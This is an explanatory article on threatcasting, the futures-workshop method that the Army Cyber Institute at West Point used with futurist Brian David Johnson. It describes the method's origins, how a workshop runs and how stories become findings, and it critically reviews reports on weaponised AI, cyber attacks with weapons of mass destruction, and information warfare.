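# Threatcasting at the Army Cyber Institute and its partnership with Brian David Johnson

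## What is threatcasting, and how did the Army Cyber Institute come to use it?

Threatcasting is a workshop method for thinking about dangers roughly ten years away. Small groups of people from different fields each write a story about someone who encounters a future threat, then work backwards to what defenders could do, starting now, to disrupt, mitigate or recover from it. In one such story, hijacked smart refrigerators flood a supply chain with orders for milk, and in the confusion terrorists get a dirty bomb through a Brooklyn port. The futurist Brian David Johnson developed the method, and the Army Cyber Institute (ACI) at West Point, the US Military Academy, began using it in 2016. The ACI studies cyber warfare and builds ties between the Army, universities and companies. In 2017 it was five years old and had about 50 people, according to CBS News' *Can this army think tank save us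 from a dark digital future?* Part of its job is to keep the Army from being surprised, and a ten-year view filled a gap. *Threatcasting*, a 2018 journal paper by Vanatta and Johnson, places that horizon just beyond where the operational force looks and just short of where the long-range thinkers at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command begin.

### From chip design to threats

The ten-year horizon dates from Johnson's work at Intel in the early 2000s, before the Army took an interest in it. Johnson was Intel's first futurist. A new microprocessor took the company about ten years to design, develop and deploy, so it had to guess what people would want from a computer a decade later. According to *Threatcasting*, the method's textbook (Johnson, Vanatta and Coon, 2021), Intel later also used his forecasts to plan its workforce, choose partners and possible acquisitions, write patents and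 guide its marketing. Johnson called this work futurecasting. Threatcasting applies the same procedure to futures that an organisation wants to avoid.

For the Army's work, Vanatta and Johnson justify the ten-year horizon differently. They argue that a decade outlasts a political administration, an executive's appointment, and most participants' current bosses and projects, so people can set aside their attachment to the present. It is also near enough that the stories need not come straight out of a science fiction novel. These reasons are sensible, but the horizon was originally based on the chip-making cycle, and the paper reports no test of ten years against five or fifteen. Chase Cunningham, a Navy veteran and security analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought ten years was far too long for cyber threats. He told CBS News that forecasting more than a couple of years out was "like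 throwing darts at a wall."

The date of the turn to threats is less clear. In their 2017 magazine article *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?*, Johnson and Vanatta say the method emerged in 2007 as a variation on futurecasting. The CBS News piece, first published by CNET the same year, draws on interviews with both of them and puts the start eight years earlier, in about 2009. The textbook's preface goes from Intel in the early 2000s to the finished method without dating the change. A later date, 2011, also circulates, as does the claim that the word first officially appeared in a 2014 Colorado Springs newspaper story about firefighting. The early dates may refer to the practice and the later ones to the name, but that is a guess. Johnson is a source for the 2007 date and probably for the 2009 one, and neither article cites a document from the time.

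Whichever year the Army began using threatcasting, it was not the first to do so. The textbook describes Johnson's earlier work with the US Air Force Academy on cyber warfare, lethal autonomous devices and nuclear proliferation, and with the Federal Emergency Management Agency on wildfires and earthquakes. Planners cannot prevent those disasters, which may help explain why the method includes finding ways to mitigate threats and recover from them as well as ways to disrupt them.

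### What it borrows and what it changes

Threatcasting is largely an assembly of older techniques, and its developers present it that way.

The Delphi method gathers forecasts from a panel of experts, usually to reach consensus. Brown (2021), in *Thinking Like a Futurist*, a doctoral dissertation on threatcasting, describes the standard version, in which the experts answer anonymously over several rounds, with controlled feedback in between, and the organisers combine the answers statistically. In threatcasting, each expert instead records a short talk without consulting the others, and the organisers are happy for the talks to contradict one another. The workshop participants, most of them practitioners, then imagine future scenarios in groups, and any consensus comes from the analysts who read their stories afterwards. Brown still treats this as a modified Delphi, though the resemblance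 is fairly weak because threatcasting drops both the anonymity and the statistics.

Johnson and Vanatta direct their strongest criticism at scenario planning, which they also call an ancestor of their method. They describe a version in which planners pick two driving forces, let each one rise or fall, and get four possible futures. A car maker might combine gas prices with unemployment and ask what its sales would look like in each case. They object that the real future may not lie at the extremes of either force, that something outside the pair, such as regulation, may matter more, and that the exercise doesn't give the company specific things to do. The first two objections are fair criticisms of the two-force version, but the third is too harsh on the tradition as a whole. Brown himself quotes Herman Kahn, one of scenario planning's founders, who in 1967 defined a scenario as a set of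 hypothetical future events that clarifies a chain of causes "as well as their decision points."

A futures wheel starts from one change in the present, such as a new technology, and traces its consequences, then the consequences of those. Threatcasting does the same but focuses on how they affect one invented person in one place, which forces the group to be specific. Johnson already had a tool for this in the science fiction prototype, a short, fact-based story about a person facing a future problem. He had published a book on it in 2011.

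Backcasting is the second half of the method. In its original form, planners choose a future they want and work back to the present to find policies that would get them there. US military planning is similar, as Brown points out, because it begins from a desired end state. Threatcasting instead works back from a future nobody wants. The groups look for gates, which are actions that defenders control and could take against the threat, and flags, which are events that defenders do not control and that signal the threat is getting closer.

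Brown cites a 2008 review of more than 25 foresight methods and says that none of them explicitly does what threatcasting does, though he acknowledges that he assumed the method was unique before he began. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston and wrote the foreword to the textbook by Johnson and colleagues, saw more continuity with existing methods. Threatcasting immediately reminded him of the approach his own programme teaches, with some additions by Johnson. Hines's view seems better supported, because the parts of the method are familiar and the novelty is in its starting point and how it combines them.

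### The partnership

The ACI hosted its first workshop at West Point over two days in August 2016. *A Widening Attack Plain* (Johnson, 2017), the resulting report, names 25 participants. Nearly two-thirds were from the Army, 13 from the ACI and three from other parts of the service. The method also calls for outsiders, and the other nine participants included Chris Claremont, who wrote X-Men comics, a member of the New York Police Department, two people from the California College of the Arts, and people from Citigroup and the financial company USAA.

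Johnson, by then the futurist in residence at Arizona State University (ASU), wrote the report. His counterpart at the ACI was Major Natalie Vanatta, an applied mathematician and the institute's deputy chief of research. Colonel Andrew Hall, the ACI's director, had taken part in the workshop and spoke for the project in public. When a reporter expressed surprise that the institute was discussing cyborg soldiers, Hall replied that it had to think about such things before it could count on them or discount them.

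In February 2017, the Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* formally announced the first report and a new Threatcasting Lab at ASU, which had opened on Valentine's Day. The Lab was to hold two sessions a year for five years, alternating between the east (West Point and Washington) and the west (Tempe and San Francisco), and to publish a report on each. Johnson said there would also be a textbook, a workbook and video tutorials so that military academies, universities and companies could run their own workshops. The ACI promised to take the findings to the Army's senior leaders, offer them to cadets and the war colleges as research topics, and try to get some of the proposed actions onto the list of strategic issues that the Army's Chief of Staff publishes each year.

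The second session took place on schedule in Tempe in May 2017. Vanatta (2017) reports in *Envisioning the Future to Empower Action* that ACI and ASU jointly sponsored it and that 47 participants produced 22 futures on subjects including artificial intelligence, covert intelligence gathering and the growing complexity of code. The results appeared in *The New Dogs of War*, by the Army Cyber Institute and the Threatcasting Lab.

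Later sessions are harder to count. Brown drew on scenarios from five workshops held between 2017 and 2020, and on another about extremism that he helped run in October 2020 with participants from the ACI. Beum (2021), in *Building relationships to combat future cyber threats*, announced one more for April 2021, which the ACI hosted with the Army's 75th Innovation Command. Its premise was that China had won and replaced the West as the dominant power. If the Tempe session is one of Brown's five, this makes seven sessions in the five years of the plan, which called for ten. There may have been others, because Brown chose workshops for their bearing on extremism. He also does not say that the ACI sponsored all five, so some of the seven may not have been joint sessions. The workshops had stopped alternating between coasts by October 2020 at the latest, when the one on extremism met online.

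### Money and people

The funding was small. *Cyber Threatcasting*, Arizona State University's record of the main award, lists $268,034 from Army Materiel Command for a "cooperative partnership" between the Lab and the ACI. The award averaged about $115,000 a year from 17 June 2019 to 16 October 2021, starting more than two years after the announcement. For the earlier period, Vanatta and Johnson's 2018 paper states that the research received no specific grant from any funding agency.

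The ACI also sponsored Jason Brown, an Army officer, to take a doctorate at ASU, which he completed in May 2021 with a dissertation on threatcasting. Andrew Maynard chaired his committee, and Johnson, whom Brown calls his mentor, was a member. The dissertation deals mainly with post-analysis, in which analysts look for patterns across all the scenarios after a workshop. Johnson, Vanatta and Cyndi Coon, a colleague of Brown's at the Lab, published the promised textbook, also in 2021.

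The fullest descriptions of the method therefore all come from people who ran it or learned it from Johnson. They are good sources on procedure, but they have an obvious stake in the question of whether threatcasting works.

### Where the partnership stands

The latest joint publication on record, *Microtargeting Unmasked* (Lindsay, Brown and colleagues, August 2023), examines personalised threats to soldiers and police officers. Johnson led the project, and Hall was a co-author. The Lab held a West Point award for work on the subject from May 2022 to May 2023.

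By then both institutions had other partners. *What could protect us from future cyber threats?* (Hares, 2022) describes a workshop that Johnson led and Mastercard hosted in Dublin, and names Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre as another user of the method. The ACI gave $250,000 to a disinformation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, according to the Strauss Center's *UT's Global Disinformation Lab (GDIL) Receives Army Cyber Institute Grant* (2023). It held a workshop with the university the same year. The Threatcasting Lab also had a $250,000 Defense Department award that did not come through the ACI. That award ended in December 2024, according to Arizona State University's *Threatcasting Lab Scope of Work for SECUREAmerica Institute*.

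No joint workshop from 2025 or 2026 has come to light. The last joint workshop that can be dated to the month is the October 2020 session on extremism, although the microtargeting project came later. In August 2026, the Threatcasting Lab's home page still invited visitors to join a mailing list for upcoming workshops but gave no dates. The Lab still has a place in the university. Its *Mastercard News* page, from the same month, lists three ASU units as the Lab's members, including the Advanced Capabilities for National Security Institute.

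The Army Cyber Institute (ACI) at West Point still describes its work in general terms, as preparing the Army for tomorrow's cyber problems. Brown's role there is a more specific sign of threatcasting. As of June 2026, West Point's *Jason C. Brown* page listed him as a lieutenant colonel and ACI research scientist who studies emerging threats "as a futurist" and leads a research division on cyber law, policy and strategy.

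## How does a threatcasting workshop run?

A threatcasting workshop usually takes one or two days, though the organisers start preparing weeks earlier. Vanatta and Johnson divide the method into four phases: research synthesis, in which small groups digest the expert inputs; futurecasting, in which they write a story; backcasting; and analysis, which a separate team does afterwards. Brown adds preparation as Phase Zero. Threatcasting West, held in Tempe on 1 and 2 May 2017, is a useful example of these steps because the Army Cyber Institute and Threatcasting Lab printed the groups' raw worksheets at the back of their report.

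### Preparation

The organisers first settle the topic and its limits, a research question narrow enough to answer, and how the findings will be used. Brown calls this the threatcasting foundation. For a 2020 workshop on weapons of mass destruction, the intended uses included telling the Defense Threat Reduction Agency what to do and whom to work with.

To choose themes, the organisers ask senior leaders in the field and thinkers outside it what worries them most, or what they feel nobody has looked at yet. Vanatta and Johnson warn that if the subject is too broad, participants struggle to focus and their stories are less detailed. The Tempe workshop had four themes, which was a lot for two days: AI, covert intelligence, complex code, and the division of work between people and machines.

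The organisers then look for experts, each of whom normally records a talk of 10 to 15 minutes on where a field is heading over the next decade and what the participants should bear in mind. The Tempe organisers also used existing talks, including Sam Harris's public TED talk on keeping control of AI and a conference talk by the anthropologist Genevieve Bell. The sixth speaker was Vanatta, one of the people running the workshop, who summarised interviews with other experts.

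Most participants should be practitioners, by which Vanatta and Johnson mean people who know from their own work how to disrupt, mitigate or recover from a threat. The later part of the workshop depends on them, because a group that invents an attack on a supply chain will not think of many useful defences if nobody in it understands procurement. The organisers add a few outsiders, some trained futurists and some young people for fresh views. According to the Threatcasting Lab's one-page summary, *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2017), the 47 people at Tempe included Secret Service strategists, staff from several Army commands, academics from three universities, cadets from West Point and the Air Force Academy, and employees of Intel, Lockheed Martin and Capital One.

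Brown considers the choice of experts and participants one of the most critical parts of the method, because they generate all the data that the analysts later use. He grants that the pool is "arguably not a random" one but defends this as deliberate, since the organisers want people who could act on the threats and people who will disagree with one another. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but a different group could have identified different threats.

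The organisers assign people with different backgrounds to groups of three or four. Vanatta and Johnson want the groups small enough for everyone to speak and to argue a point through. The groups are supposed to stay together throughout, but Group 1214, whose story Vanatta and Johnson use as their example, appears to have been a merger of groups 12 and 14, which filled in separate worksheets earlier in the workshop.

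Every Tempe story took place in 2027. The 2018 paper's reasons for looking ten years ahead were to get past current bosses and projects and to fill a gap in the Army's planning. Vanatta and Johnson's textbook with Coon adds practical reasons. Most organisations plan no more than two to five years ahead, so a ten-year story takes them past their existing plans, while current research still has some bearing on it. Many of the stories are also grim, and participants need to feel there is time to prevent them. Brown adds that a much shorter horizon might leave defenders too little time to act on the early signs.

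### From talks to numbered lists

The Threatcasting Lab likes to open with a poem, often a passage about time from T. S. Eliot's "Burnt Norton", to shake people out of their working routine. Then everyone listens to all the expert talks. At Tempe each group also took notes on one talk and afterwards filled in a research synthesis workbook, a spreadsheet with four main columns for a point from the talk, its larger implication for the future, whether that implication was positive or negative, and what "we" should do about it. The "we" is deliberately vague and can mean the group, an organisation or all of humanity.

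One group that took notes on Dave Gioe's talk about cyber and human intelligence, for instance, recorded that people with security clearances were at more risk than ever. The implication was that foreign intelligence services could target the most sensitive of them. The group marked this as negative and proposed a new agency to vet and protect cleared people and their personal data.

The organisers then combined the groups' notes into one numbered list for each speaker, 90 points in all. These lists are the output of research synthesis, and the groups use them to build their stories. The last column of the table gives the points group 1214 later drew from them.

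| Speaker | Subject | Points on the list | What group 1214 drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Bell | How to question AI | 19 | AI is another manifestation of what it means to be human |
| Sam Harris | Building AI without losing control of it | 15 | There is an unregulated race to create the first super-AI |
| Dave Gioe | Cyber considerations for humans | 10 | People with security clearances are at more risk than ever |
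| Paul Thomas | Threatcasting from an economic perspective | 15 | Organisations must re-examine their economic and risk models |
| Andre LeBlanc | AI in real-world industries | 11 | The next AI will be adaptive, self-learning and intuitive, with a "singularity" |
| Natalie Vanatta | The growth of cyber and people's relationship with machines | 20 | A society of separatists has rejected AI and digital life |

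The lists contain repeats, so their counts overstate the number of distinct points. Three groups took notes on Harris, and the organisers listed the notes one after another without merging them. As a result, three of his 15 points make the same claim, that human intelligence is nowhere near the peak. Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) appears three times on Vanatta's list.

### Rolling the dice

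Each group now rolls a 20-sided die to pick one point from each list. The worksheets allowed five minutes for this and included instructions to pick quickly and not worry about conflicting points. On the second day, the groups also added a "wild card" point and rolled to choose the attacker. An even number meant a criminal organisation and an odd number meant a state-sponsored actor. Every group drew from the full lists, so two groups could get the same point.

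Leaving aside the attacker and the wild card, the number of possible combinations is

19 × 15 × 10 × 15 × 11 × 20 = 9,405,000.

The workshop produced 22 scenarios by its own count and 23 by Brown's, or roughly one for every 400,000 possible combinations. Because some points were repeated, there were fewer than 9.4 million distinct starting positions, but even a tenth of that number would have been far more than 47 people could turn into scenarios in two days.

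Participants roll dice to select points because, according to the Army Cyber Institute and Threatcasting Lab, people who choose for themselves often pick "easy" points that fit their own view of the future. A roll can force a group that wants to write about killer robots to deal with insurance markets as well. This seems a sensible precaution, although Vanatta and Johnson don't compare groups that rolled with groups that chose.

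It is also a fairly weak one, because the group still decides what to make of its points. In Vanatta and Johnson's account of group 1214's story, the race for super-AI is easy to recognise, but the separatists do not appear, though the group did call its scenario "Revenge of the Luddites". Vanatta's numbered list doesn't mention separatists in those words, so the group may have been paraphrasing freely, or the separatists may have been its wild card. Dice also can't do much about a worry that the whole room shares. At the 2020 workshop, held as reports of a new virus were spreading from China, most groups wrote first about biological attacks, and the moderators had to ask for something else in the next round.

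The dice select from lists that the participants wrote, based on talks that the organisers chose, so the scenarios are not a statistical sample. Each point on a list has the same chance of being selected, whether it is a near certainty or a passing remark, and a point that three groups wrote down has three chances. After the roll, the group makes up the rest. If ten of the 22 stories had involved blackmail, the analysts could have learned something about the talks and the participants, but nothing about the probability of blackmail in 2027. According to the textbook, the goal "is not to predict the future".

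### A person in a place with a problem

With its six points as background, the group invents one person. It decides where the person lives, what they do for a living, who their family and community are, and what a normal day looks like. The organisers want as much detail as possible, and the scribes' worksheets at Tempe included an instruction to write for someone who was not in the room. The group then works out how the threat reaches this person. Vanatta and Johnson call the result an effects-based model, because the group starts with the threat's effect on a person and works outwards, rather than starting with a weapon or method of attack.

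Group 1214's person was Gill, a tech billionaire working with American researchers on an AI that distributes electricity more efficiently in cities. The organisers had put no limits on who the person could be or where they lived, and this group, like several others, looked outside the United States. Gill's childhood friend, the president of a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country, persuades him to move the team there with promises of money and government support. The AI comes online in 2027, and the researchers soon learn that their hosts are using it to direct an army of robots against a neighbouring country, where the attacks most disrupt the urban power grid. The friend has been passing the technology to his government all along. The team, now in danger, appeals to Washington for help, and the host country invades a second neighbour.

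A group turns a premise into a story like this by answering questions from a prepared list, such as how the person first hears of the threat and what they will fail to understand until later. At Tempe, each group chose two questions from the list and had 15 minutes to answer them.

The group then considers the same event from the adversary's side, again choosing two questions. The options cover the barriers the attacker faces, the technology and business models that would help, the partners the attacker would need, and the training involved. Military groups can work through the Army's standard planning headings, from doctrine and organisation to personnel and facilities.

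This step should expose an implausible story, and it was useful for group 1214. The host country's main obstacle was its lack of any expertise in AI or robotics, which explains why it lured Gill. It also had to build up its own research capability and find an industrial partner willing to manufacture a robot army without attracting suspicion.

Moderators, usually trained futurists, walk round the room while the groups work. They answer questions, but their main job is to challenge each group on whether its story is plausible and accurate, and to ask leading questions that expose its assumptions. The second-day worksheets required each group to stop after describing its person and the threat, call in a facilitator and debate the idea before continuing. How well this works must depend heavily on the moderator, since the check is one person's judgement on the spot.

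The timings on the worksheets add up to 50 minutes for a complete story: five for the dice, 15 for the person and the threat, and 15 for each of the two sets of questions. The haste shows in details such as one group's choice of Kevin Bacon as the mayor of Galveston, Texas. This phase produces a detailed outline, and the polished stories in the published reports come later. Gill's story changed along the way. In the workshop report, he is a millionaire whose AI is supposed to manage the world's energy and end climate change, not just make a city's grid more efficient.

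### Working backwards

Once a group has its threat, it asks what defenders could do between the present and 2027. It lists these possible actions, called gates, such as adopting a technology or changing a policy. It also lists flags, which are outside events that warn of the threat. A flag should be hard or impossible to reverse.

Group 1214 proposed three gates:

- Governments, with help from universities and industry, should work out which AI research has both civilian and military uses, so that researchers know what others could turn into a weapon and how to protect themselves.
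- Countries should secure their national infrastructure and build in backups for critical systems, which would make any attack harder.
- AI research should be an open, collective human effort that no single country or company controls.

Vanatta and Johnson themselves describe the call for open research as aspirational. It also conflicts with the idea of identifying dangerous research, because open publication would give a country like Gill's host much of what it wanted without having to deceive anyone. None of the gates covers the manufacturer of the robots, which seems to be the part of the plot an intelligence service would be most likely to notice.

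The group's three flags were:

- Market forces and public demand create strong economic incentives to develop AI faster.
- AI and other technologies spread until private companies can run space and cyber operations as well as states can, and begin to drive national and international policy.
- The host country has plenty of money but limited technology and too little regional influence to hold on to power.

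These are hard to use as warnings. The group didn't say how strong an incentive or how capable a company would have to be to count. The host country's imbalance is more a lasting condition than an event, and it would fit several real states at almost any time.

Other groups had trouble distinguishing gates from flags. This may have been partly because the worksheet had a "responsible party" column for both, although defenders by definition do not control flags. The Galveston group listed the proliferation of AI systems as a flag and then made the federal government responsible for regulating it, which sounds more like a gate. Vanatta and Johnson treat the lists as first attempts and expect the workshop's closing discussion and the later analysis to add to them.

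Finally, the groups put actions in order by setting milestones, with one list for the first four years (2018 to 2022 at Tempe) and another for the next four (2022 to 2026). Splitting the period this way gives someone a task to begin at once, which a list of gates alone does not. In the Galveston story, the mayor rushes AI into the port before an election, a local start-up buys a component from a Kremlin-sponsored supplier, and contaminated food gets through and kills people. For the first four years, the group wanted the state and federal governments to revisit their purchasing rules, and industry and government to develop AI standards together. For the next four, it wanted legislation on using AI in homeland security, and software that could check other AI software.

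### Repeating the exercise

Groups normally go through the story and the backcasting three or four times, rolling the dice again each time. Vanatta and Johnson say that people need at least one round to get used to the workbooks and the moderators' questions. After that, they can explore more widely, and the moderators push them harder.

The Tempe workshop seems to have run only about two rounds. There is one set of story worksheets for each day, and 47 people in groups of no more than four would make at least 12 groups. Three full rounds would have produced 36 scenarios or more, well above the 22 reported. Many of the stories were therefore first attempts by people who had just learned the method.

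After backcasting, each group tells its story to the whole room, describing the threat and then working back through what could be done about it. At the end of the session, everyone looks for patterns across the stories and for subjects that nobody covered. According to Brown, most participants then hear no more about the project until the analysts have drafted their findings and want comments.

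## How do the stories become findings, and what did the reports say?

A workshop leaves the organisers with a few dozen hurried stories, each with its own gates and flags. Turning these into a report, a step called post-analysis, takes several months. Johnson told Brown that for years he "would never show my clients how the sausage is made", and that the clients never cared. Brown describes the work in the most detail, because he was one of three analysts on a February 2020 workshop about cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

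### Coding the stories

Johnson's procedure has three rounds. In the first, summarising, the analysts check the worksheets for gaps, remove participants' names and reduce each story to a paragraph. In the second, finding meaning, they look for patterns across the stories. In the third, finding novelty, they ask which patterns answer the research question in a new way and which would help the client act. They can return to an earlier round whenever they need to.

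Finding meaning in the stories takes most of the skill. Brown did this by coding, a social science technique in which a researcher gives passages of text short labels and groups the labels. He read the stories several times, looking first for actions ("misunderstanding killers"), then for structural parts such as gates, flags and vulnerabilities, and then for broader concepts ("ransomware as a service"). Labels that appeared only once or twice could still form a category together. For example, "scaring as a tactic" and "cyber as a disrupting tactic" both went under "it's always been about disruption".

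One of Brown's categories, "tipping the chain of attack", was an early version of the report's main finding. It meant that an attacker needs only a small first push, and the damage then spreads from one part of society to the next. In one story, a vaccine meant for people contaminates fisheries, the fish die and Vietnam runs short of food. In another, a fever in Iranian cattle, rumoured to be the work of an attacker, disrupts the food supply and then public order. In a third, people in Memphis receive a false alert about a radiological explosion, overwhelm the emergency lines and start looting. Johnson, who led the analysis, preferred the word "destabilization", and the team built the report around it.

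Brown describes this analysis as inductive, with no framework to confirm or refute. But Johnson already had his word from the 2017 report on AI, where "careless destabilization" was one of the three main threats. Brown is open about this sort of influence and considers some analyst bias "a feature, not a flaw", as long as the analysts acknowledge it.

The team wanted a final list of five to seven categories and ended up with three. The analysts usually dropped ideas that only one or two groups had thought of, unless they judged them critical or unique. In 2020 they found none that qualified. Dropping rare ideas seems to be a weakness in a method meant to prevent surprise.

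According to Vanatta and Johnson, four researchers spent 30 days separately reviewing the material from the 2017 Tempe workshop. They did not share their thoughts, so that a dominant personality could not sway the others. They then met for one day, debated how to group their notes, and settled on the "three most interesting threats" and three or four larger themes. Over the next 60 days they did further research, turned some of the outlines into narratives, expanded the recommended actions and wrote the report.

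Working separately is a good safeguard, and it would have carried some weight if four people had independently arrived at the same three threats. But Vanatta and Johnson do not report how far the four agreed before they met, and a threat can be interesting without being likely. In 2020 the analysts also coded in their own ways, but Brown favours a shared spreadsheet in which they can see one another's early labels. He says this makes them more consistent, and it probably does, though partly because they can borrow each other's terms.

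### The 2020 workshop on cyber and WMD

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which counters weapons of mass destruction (WMD) for the Pentagon, commissioned the project. In ASU News' *Looking for trouble in all the right places* (2021), Johnson said the agency was very good on radiological weapons but "had no concept of" digital ones, and was trying to work out whom to partner with. A steering committee from DTRA and the Army Cyber Institute (ACI) mainly asked what threats might arise from cyber attacks coupled with WMD. It also asked whether the definition of WMD should go beyond chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

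More than 60 people came to Tempe for two days. They watched ten expert videos and worked in 15 groups to write 44 scenarios over three rounds (15, 15 and 14). COVID-19 was then spreading beyond China, and eleven of the first-round scenarios involved engineered viruses or bacteria that could target particular populations or escape medical detection. The facilitators then asked for other aspects of the subject, and the second-round scenarios added radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. For the third round, the facilitators asked for cyber threats with only "a sprinkling of WMD components".

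Brown gives two reasons for steering the groups this way. The project had to describe a range of threats, which it could not do with stories mostly about germs. DTRA also needed recommendations relevant to its work, which were easier to produce with a narrower focus. He adds that the steering moved participants from a short-term worry to "other equally probable threats".

The first reason is a good one, because a facilitator who wants breadth and sees eleven similar stories should ask for something else. But nobody had estimated the probability of any scenario, so Brown has no basis for calling the other threats equally probable. The steering also makes the number of stories on a subject a poor measure of how much it worried the participants.

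The episode also weakens the case for the ten-year horizon, which is meant to free people from the present. People who were supposed to imagine 2030 wrote about something very close to that month's news. This was only one workshop, and a new epidemic is an unusually strong distraction. Some of the videos also dealt with bioterrorism and synthetic biology, so the news may not have been the only cause.

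*Digital Weapons of Mass Destabilization* (Johnson, Brown and Massad, 2020) sorts the threats into three kinds. In cyber-aided WMD, hackers support a conventional WMD attack before, during or after it happens, or fake one. A biological hybrid is a biological weapon designed with digital tools and data. A digital weapon of mass destabilisation is a cyber attack that causes as much disruption as a WMD without using one. The table gives the report's examples of each kind. The number at the end of each scenario's label appears to be the round in which a group wrote the scenario.

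| Kind of threat | Example | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-aided, before the attack | Hackers take over small nuclear generators and cause a local meltdown | 2 |
| Cyber-aided, before the attack | Hackers crash a fleet of automated passenger planes | 3 |
| Cyber-aided, during the attack | Ransomware locks emergency dispatch systems after a radiological device explodes near the US capital | 2 |
| Cyber-aided, after the attack | Russian disinformation blames Venezuela for an engineered virus in chicken meat | 1 |
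| Cyber-aided, faked attack | A smart city's sensors report a radiological explosion that never happened | 2 |
| Biological hybrid | An attacker uses stolen genetic data to design a virus and slips it into vaccines for US military bases | 1 |
| Digital mass destabilisation | A drug cartel infects smart devices across the United States and demands parts of four states for Mexico | 3 |
| Digital mass destabilisation | Hackers corrupt sensor data on automated farms and crops fail worldwide | 3 |

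The examples follow the facilitators' instructions fairly closely. The biological hybrid comes from the first round, most of the cyber-aided attacks come from the second, and both cases of digital destabilisation come from the third, when the facilitators asked for cyber threats. But these are only a few of the 44 scenarios, and Brown also found his "tipping" pattern in the earlier rounds, so the match could be partly chance.

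The idea was also in the material that participants received. David Aucsmith, a researcher at the University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory, argued in his video that an attack on trust in computer-controlled machinery could be the cyber equivalent of a WMD. The committee had asked about widening the definition before anyone wrote a story, so the workshop developed an existing idea.

Johnson and colleagues argue for the new term on the grounds that an adversary wants strategic advantage, and mass killing is only one way to get it. They cite Russia's 2017 cyber attack on Ukraine, which shut down banks, airports and government agencies, and spread through the shipping company Maersk to ports around the world. They want DTRA to develop doctrine that treats cyber destabilisation as a weapon of mass effect. Some of their other recommendations are easier to act on:

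- DTRA should help cities and states rehearse WMD attacks, and encourage checks for radiation in the food chain.
- Government should set standards for handling genetic data, secure the supply of vaccines, and hold drills for evacuating cities.
- Companies should practise for failures of critical infrastructure and share information that helps to trace cyber attacks.

The WMD Center rejected the wider definition in *Cyber Threats and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021), published by the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies. It wrote that it did not consider classing cyber threats as WMD "warranted or advantageous" for the United States at that time. The Center's position seems easier to defend, because Johnson and colleagues concede that "mass" has no clear definition, and without one it is hard to say which large cyber attacks would count. Their observation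 that attackers may care more about disruption than casualties is useful whether or not cyber attacks are classed as WMD.

The news also affected the writing of the report. The analysts worked during the first months of the pandemic, and their flags include changes in working life caused by the "2020 pandemic", which nobody could have written at the February workshop. They acknowledge that no scenario covered the security risk of mass working from home, yet they recommend research on protecting the link between home and office networks. Another set of flags begins with state and federal authorities disagreeing over a pandemic and ends with food shortages and angry governors. ASU News opened its interview with this sequence because it was close to real events. Johnson and colleagues cite no workshop scenario for it, so it may not be a forecast from before the pandemic.

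### Weaponised AI, 2017

The main finding of the earlier Tempe workshop was that an adversary could use AI to watch huge numbers of people, find those with something to hide and blackmail them into working as agents. More than ten stories were variations on this. In one, a stranger on a train to London shows a Goldman Sachs programmer a compromising video of her and demands that she insert code into the bank's trading bots. The Army Cyber Institute and Threatcasting Lab argued that public debate had concentrated on superintelligence and killer robots and neglected this simpler, nearer-term weapon.

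The second threat was the "AI weapons factory", which the story of Gill illustrates. Inspectors looking for a nuclear weapons plant can watch for plutonium and centrifuges, but a team building an AI weapon needs much the same people and equipment as a computer games studio. The remaining threat, "careless destabilization", was that society might foresee the economic and social damage from AI and do nothing about it.

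The recommended actions cover every sector. Companies should build checks and "kill" switches into AI, stop any one person from having too much authority over data, and set up whistleblower programmes to protect staff from blackmail. Government should consider requiring people to disclose when someone approaches them to use AI for harm, registering AI hardware, and creating an international body to prevent AI from being weaponised. Ports that rely on AI for security should keep human spot checks. Many of these are actions to "explore and debate", which does not settle who would do what. The ACI and the Lab also conclude that the United States must be first to develop "true" AI, which is hard to reconcile with their call for international oversight.

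Some of the broader themes probably come from the way the exercise was set up. The analysts noticed that attackers in the stories nearly always worked slowly, and wondered whether quick cyber attacks would still be possible in 2027. But the groups had to fill in worksheets with a ten-year chain of events and milestones, which favours a slow plot. The analysts also noticed that the heroes were mostly human, but the groups had instructions to write about a person.

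### Information warfare, 2020

*Information Warfare and the Future of Conflict* (Johnson, Draudt and colleagues, 2020) drew on three workshops. Participants in the first looked at society broadly and came up with the idea of "information disorder machines", automated systems that tailor disinformation to individuals while reaching whole populations. The second workshop related information warfare to the Army's plans for fighting in 2028. At the third, students and faculty of the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey worked backwards from two composite scenarios to identify actions for the Defense Department.

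The main finding is that a country can be at war and at peace at the same time, depending on the observer and the context. Johnson and colleagues use "quantum" as a metaphor for this view of conflict. Brown, a co-author, uses the finding as his example of "evolutionary novelty", his term for a rare finding that permanently changes how people see the future. That description seems too strong, because the Army's own 2018 concept, which the workshops used as a starting point, already included phases of competition before and after armed conflict.

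The recommendations fall under five headings: the decline of the American "brand" abroad, control of the narrative, protecting the force, countering China's soft power, and using disruption and delay to buy time. To protect soldiers from manipulation, Johnson and colleagues suggest training, support for families, and possibly separate information networks. They recognise that such networks could shield troops from views that differ from Defense Department policy, and that nobody can fully control social media. One team of participants wanted to be able to insert an American narrative into any system at any time. Johnson and colleagues call this hubris, partly because the military lacks people with the necessary languages and cultural knowledge.

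The report lists many flags, from automated deepfakes to calls for states to secede. It says that how best to monitor flags on this scale "remains unsolved", and the WMD report says the same. This is a serious gap, since flags are supposed to provide the early warning.

### Microtargeting and the Indo-Pacific

Lindsay and colleagues' 2023 report on microtargeting covers attacks on individuals and emphasizes both acting before an attack and recovering afterwards. The ACI sponsored it and Arizona State University (ASU) published it. The same worry appears in earlier reports, from AI-assisted blackmail in 2017 to the psychological profiling of soldiers in 2020. Johnson worked on all three projects, so the different groups may not have arrived at this worry independently, and the repetition is weak evidence that the threat is real.

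For *Cyber Competition in the Indo-Pacific Gray Zone 2035* (Lentz, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the ACI moved the method away from ASU and worked with the Global Disinformation Lab at the University of Texas at Austin. The gray zone is hostile activity that stops short of open war. The workshop took place in Austin in October 2023. Following the usual procedure, practitioners wrote 25 scenarios about people in particular places facing threats. A team of analysts then studied the scenarios and added research on the region to produce indicators and recommendations.

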